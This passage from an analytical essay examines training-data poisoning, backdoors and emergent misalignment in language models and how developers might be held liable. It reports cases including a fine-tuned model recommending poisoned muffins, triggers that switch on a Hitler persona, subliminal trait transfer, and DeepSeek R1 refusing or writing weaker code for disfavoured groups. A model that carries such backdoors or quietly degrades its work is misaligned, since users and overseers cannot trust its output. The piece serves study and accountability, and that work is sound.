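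That dose was about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500, using a less effective trigger, the backdoor produced a dangerous action on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contained roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study.

It is not obvious why larger models showed a stronger effect in one study and a weaker effect in the other. Perhaps ordinary fine-tuning overwrites a general preference more easily than a fixed response to a particular cue. Neither team trained a model close to the size of a commercial one.

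### Nightshade and the Pravda network

Some people poison data for sympathetic reasons. *Nightshade* (2023) presents a tool that artists can use to alter their pictures before posting them online. The changes are hard for people to see, but an image generator that trains on enough of these pictures learns to draw the wrong thing for a particular word. The paper suggests that such tools might encourage developers to negotiate licences for the pictures they use.

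An artist who uses Nightshade wants the bad output, so on intent alone she is as responsible for it as the marketing agency is for its advertisement. But she has altered only her own work, which affects only developers who train on it. The main damage is a generator that draws badly, and a developer who took her pictures without permission has little right to complain. Her actions would be harder to defend if she had put altered pictures into a public collection of medical scans, because then a patient might be hurt.

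The Pravda network is a less sympathetic example, though its effect is uncertain. It is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, it published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read the articles, and The Decoder reports that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports an early warning from the American Sunlight Project that the network seemed to be targeting chatbots rather than human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories and reported that they repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time.

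*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, each asked the same 13 questions repeatedly, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support a falsehood. The paper criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones meant to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. It attributes the problem to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot uses whatever it can find. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in reply to very specific questions on such subjects. The test was small and took place on one day in April 2025, so it does not settle the matter for current chatbots.

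The network may not have poisoned any training data. Many chatbots search the web before answering, and NewsGuard's own report, quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), describes the target as the chatbots' "retrieved data". A false article that turns up in a search does not change the model's weights. The company running the chatbot can block the site the same day, whereas it may need further training to remove a falsehood the model learned in pretraining. Blocking a known propaganda site is so easy that a company has little excuse for failing to do it. Alyukov and colleagues likewise say that their explanation does not absolve developers.

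### The poisoner, the developer and the deployer

The marketing agency deserves most of the blame for the recommendation. It acted purposely, and it makes no difference that it could not know which chatbots would pick up its pages. Its aim was as specific as the developer's in the promotion version. But the patient may never find out who the agency was, or may find that it is abroad or has no money.

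She would then turn to the developer, whose training was broad and intentions innocent. That rules out an intentional wrong but not negligence. Somebody else's deliberate wrongdoing does not automatically excuse a party whose carelessness made it possible. American courts have held landlords liable to tenants who were attacked in poorly secured buildings, when earlier crimes had made an attack foreseeable. She would ask whether poisoning was similarly foreseeable and whether the developer could reasonably have done more to prevent it.

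The deployer, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, may be a different business, such as a pharmacy chain. It cannot inspect the training data, but it decides what happens to the model's outputs. Hu and colleagues argue that because nobody can guarantee clean data, the more practical defence is to check an agent's actions before they take effect, restrict what it can do, and ask a person to approve risky commands. The pharmacy chain could have ordinary software compare each recommendation with a list of conditions that rule the drug out. This would have protected the patient in all five versions of the example, whatever the cause of the bad advice. A chain that skipped this check would bear a large share of the blame, even though it played no part in poisoning the data.

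### Reasonable care over data

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known American test of negligence in 1947. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

B < P × L

The 2025 experiment mainly affects P, because it makes it much harder for developers to argue that poisoning is less likely to succeed as datasets grow. But B is still very large for some precautions. Someone reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 6,500 years to read 260 billion tokens. Software can scan all of it, but if a poisoner planted 2,500 documents, a filter that removed nine in ten would still leave 250. Graf and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite the web text before training, which removed the cruder kinds of poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted.

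Reasonable care could therefore mean recording where each document came from, giving less weight to anonymous text, and being more careful with subjects where a mistake would injure someone. It cannot mean keeping out every poisoned document. In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, Sackley draws a similar lesson from the experiment, complaining that years of audits have concentrated on the outputs of AI systems and largely ignored where the data came from.

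It should also include testing, although testing catches some kinds of poison much better than others. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer could test carefully and still miss a backdoor. The agency's poison has no trigger, so the chatbot recommends the brand to anybody with a sore back, and a developer that asked it a few dozen questions about back pain and ulcers would probably notice. It seems fair to hold the developer of a health chatbot liable for skipping those questions, but not for every backdoor that nobody knew how to find.

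Knowledge of the 2025 result does raise the standard, in my-word-against-yours disputes about foreseeability above all.

 

A developer that now pretrains a model on the open web can hardly claim it believed the size of its dataset would protect it. Anthropic published the experiment's result partly so that defenders would not be "caught unaware of attacks they thought were impossible". The 2025 International AI Safety Report highlighted the result, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), and law firms told their readers about it, as Whittaker of Burges Salmon did in *AI safety*. Anthropic would find it especially hard to plead ignorance, because its own staff helped run the experiment.

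The change is still modest. Souly and colleagues cite work from 2023 arguing that poisoning web data was practical, so the risk was foreseeable before their experiment. A defendant could also point out that the researchers trained models to write gibberish rather than to give bad medical advice. The result matters only for negligence, since recklessness would probably still require a specific warning, such as a pharmacist's email reporting that the chatbot keeps recommending one brand to people with ulcers.

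### Tracing the poison to its source

After such an email, the developer would want to know which documents were responsible. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed an early method for answering that question, which they tested on image classifiers and malware detectors. It starts from one bad output and works by elimination:

1. Sort the training examples into groups according to how they affect the model's weights.
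2. Make the model "unlearn" one group, which approximates retraining without it.
3. If the bad output persists, the group was not needed to produce it, so discard the group as innocent.
4. Divide what is left and repeat until no more groups can go.

Working with groups makes sense because poisoned examples usually act together, and removing one of them may change nothing. Across the attacks in the main tests, over 98.4% of the examples the method identified as poisoned were poisoned, and it found over 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The method can also help show that an error was unrelated to poisoning. An ordinary error tends to change when the model unlearns any large part of its data, so the method finds no group it can rule out and stops. In the team's tests, it never classified an ordinary error as poisoning.

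These results do not carry over easily to language models. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, tried the 2022 method on code-completion models, and it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned fine-tuning examples. Their own method missed 3% or less. It has a language model describe what is wrong with the bad code, retrieves the 500 training examples most similar to it, and asks the language model which of them do the same unsafe thing. When the team removed the examples the method identified, the attacks almost stopped working.

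The method also flags clean examples. In one test it wrongly flagged 40 of 80,000, which Gao and colleagues report as a false positive rate of 0.00. But there were only 20 poisoned examples, so about two-thirds of the examples it flagged were clean. These errors hardly matter to a developer cleaning up a dataset, who can delete all 60 examples, but they matter a great deal if somebody might sue the people who wrote them, because a programmer who made the same mistake honestly would be on the list too.

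*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to trace poison to a participant instead of a document. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Text from the open web comes with no list of participants, and a document's author may be anonymous.

Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might construct a bad output that their tracing method would attribute to an innocent data supplier. They say that nobody should assign blame without reliable records of where the data came from and a person to confirm the finding. Parties to a lawsuit could also misuse tracing. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) notes that someone acting in bad faith could try several tracing methods and present only the one that supports their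 claim. A court could guard against this by requiring experts to disclose every method they ran. Checking the methods themselves is harder because, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out, real training data do not come with correct answers to check the results against.

Shan's and Gao's methods both require the training data, which the developer holds. If the developer has deleted it, nobody can use either method to show that an outsider poisoned the model, and the developer loses what might have been its best defence. A duty to keep training data, with a record of each document's source, would therefore help careful developers as well as injured patients. Complying would be expensive for web-scale pretraining data but cheap for the few thousand examples in a typical fine-tuning dataset.

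## Narrow training with broad side effects: the insecure-code experiments

Knowing the source of every document in a model's training data may not be enough to explain why the model gave a harmful answer. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on subjects absent from that task's data. Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026. Researchers call a model misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with the values its developer meant it to have. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task that did not call for it.

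### Six thousand pieces of bad code

Betley's team was studying how well models can describe themselves. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the researchers had already fine-tuned models to prefer risky gambles, and the models then described their own decisions as "bold". Next, the team fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests, such as one for a function that copies a file, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the team had adapted the examples from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment.

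The training did what the team wanted. GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT, had rarely written insecure code before and now did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026). But the fine-tuned models had also changed in other ways, even though the training data contained only code. One model, when asked about its wishes, wrote that it wanted to kill humans who were dangerous to it. When a researcher wrote that she was fed up with her husband, a model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley described these broader changes to Quanta Magazine as "a totally accidental finding".

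The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a short list of eight questions about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. On a longer list, the fine-tuned model's rate was 5.9%. The lower figure is the better estimate because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the team picked the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting answers.

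Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 open models twice. Only two became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. Those two were among the largest, each with more than 200 billion parameters. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate can change a good deal when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The effect is therefore real, but an expert witness should not quote 20% as the chance that any particular fine-tuned model will become misaligned.

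### The same code for a class

Betley's team ran two controls. In one, the model learned to answer the same requests with secure code, and it did not become broadly misaligned. In the other, the answers were the same insecure code, word for word, but the users in the examples asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. That model did not become broadly misaligned either, at least on the team's tests.

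Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference lay in what the answers imply about whoever gives them. Slipping a flaw into code for an unsuspecting user suggests malice, while giving a teacher the flawed example he asked for does not. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found evidence for a similar idea. They put the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every insecure-code example and removed it after training. The model still wrote insecure code, but it was much less misaligned on other subjects. They propose that the instruction makes the bad answers unsurprising, so training creates less pressure to change the model's general character.

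A developer's good purpose therefore doesn't prevent broad misalignment unless it appears in the training examples. Betley's team had an innocent purpose, and their model still gave harmful advice, such as the suggestion to bake antifreeze muffins. A university could get the same result if it fine-tuned a model to write flawed code for its own security course but forgot to mention the course in the training prompts.

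Training on the teaching version can also produce misaligned answers when questions resemble the training prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-4.1 on the same teaching data. Its rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on ordinary questions, but the average rate rose to 7.1% when the questions were reworded to include a remark about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero under both wordings. The effect in GPT-4o was tiny, at 0.3%.

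### A version with a trigger

Betley's team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. It became misaligned on other subjects too, but only with the trigger, as Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) recount in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*.

The researchers intended the trigger and the insecure code, but not the other bad behaviour that the trigger set off. If a saboteur had built the model to plant flaws in a client's software, and one of the client's employees died after taking an overdose the model recommended, the saboteur would have intended the flaws but not the death. A prosecutor would have to treat the two separately. A civil court would probably be more willing to hold him liable for both, since American courts tend to hold deliberate wrongdoers liable for a wider range of consequences than careless ones.

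A model can also acquire a trigger that nobody chose. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The team got a similar result by fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with 20% insecure code. The model appeared aligned until a system prompt told it to format its answers like code, and then 22.3% of them were misaligned.

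If a developer collected such a mixture by accident, the resulting model would generally behave well but would behave badly when the trigger appeared, so it would look very much like a model with a deliberate backdoor.

### Villains from the pretraining data

To find out why the effect spreads, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. Wrong advice in each subject produced broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice produced slightly more than absurd advice. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

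The team then compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. It searched 2.1 million features for those that had become more active and that changed the model's behaviour when the researchers turned them up or down. The feature with the strongest effect, which the team named the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

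Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many personas, or stable characters, during pretraining. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice about brakes, so strengthening the villain persona helps the model predict the training examples. It also strengthens the villain's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and looked for their origin in a million web documents. The closest matches were stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

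If that is right, a developer and a later modifier can together cause a harmful output that neither wanted. The developer trains on fiction along with everything else, and the modifier then fine-tunes on careless advice. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the reason narrow data has such broad effects as still contested.

### Data that look harmless

A careful reviewer could remove insecure code and wrong medical advice from training data because both are visibly bad. But data that a reviewer would probably approve can also produce unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model became somewhat misaligned, which did not happen with answers that expressed popular tastes.

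*Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, which Betley and a different group of colleagues released in December 2025, reports that even individually harmless training examples can cause broad misalignment. The team wrote 90 question-and-answer pairs whose answers matched details of Hitler's life, such as Wagner being his favourite composer. They gave these pairs a distinctive format and mixed them with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well, but in that format it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when asked its name.

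In another experiment from the same paper, a model learned the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. When the researchers told it that the year was 1984, the first film's release year, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator. They call this an inductive backdoor because the model inferred both the trigger and the bad behaviour, neither of which was in the training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński reproduced a related result, in which a model that had only learned to match numbers with place names, such as 91 with "Danzig", began expressing German nationalism unprompted.

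Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, can pass a trait from one model to another through data in which even a very suspicious reader would find no sign of it. A teacher model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, writes out sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers sometimes picks up the trait. The original researchers filtered out between 23% and 38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), and the trait still came through. The transfer seems to depend on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different things. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts that the effect mostly disappeared when researchers excluded those positions from training.

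It is still unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory. The student usually has to come from the same original model as the teacher, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites transfer between different models when the data cover a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular and inexpensive fine-tuning method. But *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can pick up backdoors and part of a learned skill as well as simple preferences. Developers often train models on other models' output, so a second company might fine-tune its chatbot on thousands of exercise plans written by the promotion developer's chatbot, none of which mention a pill, and find that its own chatbot favours the brand.

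The oldest of these results concerns safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a popular collection of harmless instructions and answers. They tested the model on 330 harmful instructions before and after the fine-tuning, and the share of responses with the highest possible harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama-2, an open model from Meta, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. The researchers suggest that a model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

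Both models are long out of date, but the problem persists. Training on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), and filters for toxic content would not catch such examples. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of attacks on audio models from single digits to as much as 87%.

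This damage is milder than emergent misalignment in one respect, because somebody still has to ask the model for something harmful. An emergently misaligned model can give harmful answers to ordinary questions, as with the antifreeze muffins, which came up in reply to a question about a marriage.

### What a dataset can prove

Specific training data do not always produce specific outputs. The promotion developer's dialogues were evidence of intent because they contained the harmful recommendation. A narrow dataset about something else is much weaker evidence that its developer intended the harmful output.

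Suppose the staff at the sports clinic in the side-effect version told patients to train through their injuries. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Imperial College London found that fine-tuning on bad extreme-sports advice produced more misalignment than insecure code did. The developer wanted a brisk manner from the transcripts, but might get a chatbot that tells a man with chest pains to finish his run, or gives a depressed user far worse advice. The man's lawyer could show that the training was narrow and that the developer chose every transcript, but neither fact would show that anyone wanted the advice about chest pains.

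A clean dataset would not clear the developer either. Betley's team deliberately produced a Hitler persona by training a model on answers about subjects such as composers. A company with a commission to earn could do something similar, and a doctor who read its training data would find no bad medical advice. The developer in the side-effect version could honestly present data that looked just as clean.

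An investigator would do better to find out what the company measured. If it trained eight chatbots on eight harmless-looking datasets, checked how often each one recommended the brand, and released the one that did so most, it aimed for the recommendation just as much as if it had written the dialogues itself. The evidence would be in the test results and the messages about them. If the company tested only tone of voice, that was probably all it was interested in.

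### Whether publication made the side effects foreseeable

A developer that did not intend a side effect may still have been negligent if the risk was foreseeable. In January 2025 a company could fairly have pleaded ignorance of emergent misalignment, since it surprised even the people who discovered it. That plea is much weaker in December 2026, after a *Nature* paper, considerable press coverage and dozens of follow-up studies.

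By early 2025, developers already had a weak case for claiming they could not have foreseen that fine-tuning might weaken safety training. In October 2023, Qi and colleagues had described a well-meaning company that fine-tunes a chatbot for high-school students, relies too much on the original safety training, and ends up with harmful outputs and legal liability. They told OpenAI about their results before publishing them. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* repeated the warning to policymakers in January 2024.

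It is harder to say how precisely a developer must foresee the harm. Courts generally require that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not the precise way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that nobody could have expected. The House of Lords still held the defendant liable for his burns, because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable. A patient's lawyer would say the same reasoning covers dangerous health advice from a carelessly fine-tuned health chatbot. The developer's lawyer would describe the harm more narrowly, as bad advice about chest pain from a chatbot fine-tuned on transcripts about knees.

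The patient's lawyer seems to have the better argument when the training data contained bad advice and more bad advice caused the injury. The same argument would be a stretch when the training data was number-to-city pairs and the output was German nationalism. If "something strange might happen" counted as a foreseeable kind of harm, negligence would become strict liability for anyone who fine-tunes a model.

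Research on prediction supports a distinction of roughly this kind. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others. The two rates followed a simple rule:

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here p_trained is the rate of unsafe answers in the subject the model was trained on, p_other is the rate in another subject, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects. With invented values of α = −1 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would give them to about 31% of DIY questions. When the team fitted the line to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth, the line typically explained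 about two-thirds of the variation in unsafe answers.

From this, a developer can tell that a model with a bad habit in one subject probably has it in others, but the developer still has to know which habit to measure. Hunter and colleagues trained models to have each of 24 traits and recorded what happened to the others. Training for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, which few people would have guessed. Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's recent models, predicted the side effects of fine-tuning only modestly well, with a correlation of about 0.35 at best. Running the same training on other models gave better predictions, with a correlation of 0.71. Hunter and colleagues conclude that generalization remains hard to predict. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a slightly more encouraging result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where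 they used a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well it would score afterward.

A developer that can test the finished model does not need to predict how it will behave. Under Learned Hand's formula, the burden of asking a fine-tuned chatbot a few hundred questions outside its subject is very small. Fixing the problem can also take little effort. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code well before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. In the other two, it would have kept 75% and 87%. A plaintiff could cite their description of emergent misalignment as an avoidable artefact of training too long. A defendant could cite their finding that most of the open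 models never became consistently misaligned, though this would be less persuasive from a company that uses a very large model.

Courts should take the limits of testing into account. Dubiński and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a system prompt made the task look like code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for ordinary questions. They published this result in April 2026, so a careful developer would now include some test questions that resemble its training data. Even so, a developer does not seem negligent for missing a fault that appears in about one in 250 answers under an unusual system prompt.

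Wang and colleagues saw the toxic-persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though their ordinary tests still found no misalignment. OpenAI can check for this change, but a modifier that fine-tunes GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service cannot, because it has no access to the model's activations. It would be reasonable to expect the company that sells the fine-tuning to run this check, and the modifier to test the chatbot it releases.

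A developer's responsibility depends on when it sells a model as well as when it trained it. A developer that fine-tuned a chatbot in January 2025, before anyone had heard of emergent misalignment, may have been blameless at the time. If it is still selling that chatbot in December 2026 and has never tested it outside the subject it was fine-tuned on, it has had almost two years to find the problem.

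## DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive words

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025, a month before Betley's team reported emergent misalignment. That November, the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. A saboteur who wanted to harm these groups might plant a backdoor that worked this way. But the behavior could also be an accidental result of training R1 to follow Chinese censorship rules. Outsiders can examine the model, but they don't have the training records that would show whether the behavior was deliberate.

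### CrowdStrike's test

CrowdStrike ran R1 from its weights, which anyone can download, instead of using DeepSeek's app. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the app has filters on DeepSeek's servers that interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Those filters couldn't affect the downloaded model, so anything CrowdStrike saw must have come from the weights.

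For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and added a phrase to the system prompt about who the code was for, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers used 121 configurations of these phrases and sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. An AI judge scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, or about eight mistakes. Such mistakes would create a difference between customers only if the judge was harsher on code written for some of them.

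With no phrase added to the prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%.

- Difference: 27.2 − 19 = 8.2 percentage points
- Relative rise: 8.2 ÷ 19 ≈ 43%

CrowdStrike calls this "almost 50%". In practice it means about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred.

Some of that rise probably had nothing to do with Tibet. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a September 2025 *Washington Post* report on the same research, which gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems when no place or group was named. The rate was only 4.4 points higher when Tibet was named, a relative rise of 19%. Each configuration had 250 answers, so the difference would be 68 vulnerable answers instead of 57. If the answers were independent, a gap at least that large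 would occur by chance about one time in four.

In the Lawfare column *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspects CrowdStrike of cherry-picking because it gives the rate for one very specific scenario but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. Even the full 8.2-point gap would arise by chance about once in thirty comparisons, and CrowdStrike had about 120 to choose from. The firm does say that mentioning Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure. That claim may rest on many more answers, but readers cannot check it without the averages.

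R1's highest rate of unsafe answers in the *Post*'s report was 42.1%, when the prompt said that the Islamic State would run the industrial control system. The Islamic State is opposed almost everywhere, so a learned tendency to perform badly for anyone R1 classifies as bad would explain this result at least as well as a plan to sabotage Beijing's opponents would.

### Refusals and weaker code

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. CrowdStrike read the reasoning R1 writes before its answer. In some cases, the reasoning described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" and included a detailed plan for the program, but R1 then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch".

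The refusals look like a trained policy, since DeepSeek had an obvious reason to want its model to decline requests about banned groups. A user who is refused knows it at once and can go to another model. Weaker code is more dangerous to her because she may not notice it. In a follow-up test, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur group but left out the login checks, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see the users' data.

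CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It guesses that the cause was emergent misalignment, in which training R1 to favour the Communist Party's positions also led it to associate certain names with bad things and behave badly when they came up. The firm says it lacks the information to establish the cause. In September, its senior vice president Adam Meyers and other experts had given the *Post* three possible explanations: the government directed deliberate sabotage, the training data included poor-quality code from regions like Tibet, or the model inferred without being told that rebels should get flawed code.

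A minor CrowdStrike result bears on the theory about poor-quality code. DeepSeek made several smaller models by fine-tuning existing ones on R1's answers. CrowdStrike tested one based on Llama, which Meta had pretrained, and found the same biases, often stronger. Unless Llama already had these biases, they probably came from R1's answers and not from Tibetan code in Llama's pretraining data. The smaller models can also produce political refusals, and *R1dacted* (2025) reproduces one about Tiananmen Square.

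### A failed replication

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh tried to reproduce the weaker code and could not. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, they describe four approaches:

- They gave R1 20 tasks, five times each, with two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control, and had an AI judge score the answers from 1 to 5.
- They replaced the scores with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws.
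- They tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general.
- They ran 282 examples from an existing security test, which uses ordinary software instead of an AI judge to find flaws.

They noticed no difference in any of them. In the programming tests, R1 kept working for a fictional company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology, and began refusing only when they linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

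Kroiz and Singh warn that their own methods may explain the failure. CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design, and neither of them had a background in security. Their first approach produced only 100 answers per trigger, too few to detect an eight-point gap reliably. Their judge also rated about 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a trigger, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The 282-example test avoids some of these problems and is the best evidence against a large effect, but it could still have missed a small one.

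### Booz Allen's test of five models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) extended the question to newer models. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026, mainly to see whether the code got worse when the customer was the US government.

*What's in America's Code?* mentions more than 2,800 trials, but its technical appendix counts 3,389 runs. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of those runs (30%) for vulnerabilities, or about 200 per model, spread over several tasks and many descriptions of the customer. The appendix attributes the missing scores to refusals. But even on the politically sensitive tasks, the five models' refusal rates average about 35%, so refusals alone probably do not explain why 70% of the runs went unscored.

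Fox News and Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* help to match the figures in Booz Allen's charts to the models:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government customer | Refusals of tasks sensitive to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (MiniMax) | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | +5% | 8% |
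| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | about 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Qwen's score more than doubled, which would be hard to dismiss if a larger test found the same result. DeepSeek's 5% could easily be noise. Models that refused more often did not consistently show larger changes in their code. MiniMax refused most often but had a much smaller change than Qwen, and Kimi refused a third of the tasks with no change in its code. If political training weakens code as a side effect, it does not do so in every model. In CrowdStrike's earlier test, R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

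Booz Allen checked whether the refusals were about China by writing matching requests about Russia, such as a tool to detect Russian hackers instead of Chinese ones. The appendix claims that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases", but its own chart shows that DeepSeek refused only 8% of the sensitive tasks. The comparison still suggests that many of the refusals were political rather than the result of a general reluctance to do military work.

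Booz Allen also says that the models "did not generate backdoors", meaning secret entrances in the programs they wrote, not a backdoor in the model itself. The report doesn't say whether anyone trained the models to write flawed code, only that Booz Allen has no proof that the flaws are intentional. In the webinar published with Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, one of the firm's experts compares the code to a castle wall with no secret gate but weak mortar, and another says the root cause is "hard to say".

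According to the webinar, some models that were told a routine program was for a US agency wrote up to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed before producing worse code. This reasoning may simply have distracted them. Kroiz and Singh found that R1 solved ordinary programming problems normally with the triggers present, which is evidence against this explanation for R1, but they did not test the newer models.

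Outside experts disagreed about the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural, because a real government employee would be unlikely to announce his employer. He also said Booz Allen had not published enough evidence for its causal claims. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible. He pointed out that coding agents read whole codebases, which often name their owner at the top of a file, so a model could identify the customer without being told. But he thought it "pretty implausible" that the Chinese developers had planted these triggers deliberately, and suspected they were a side effect of political fine-tuning.

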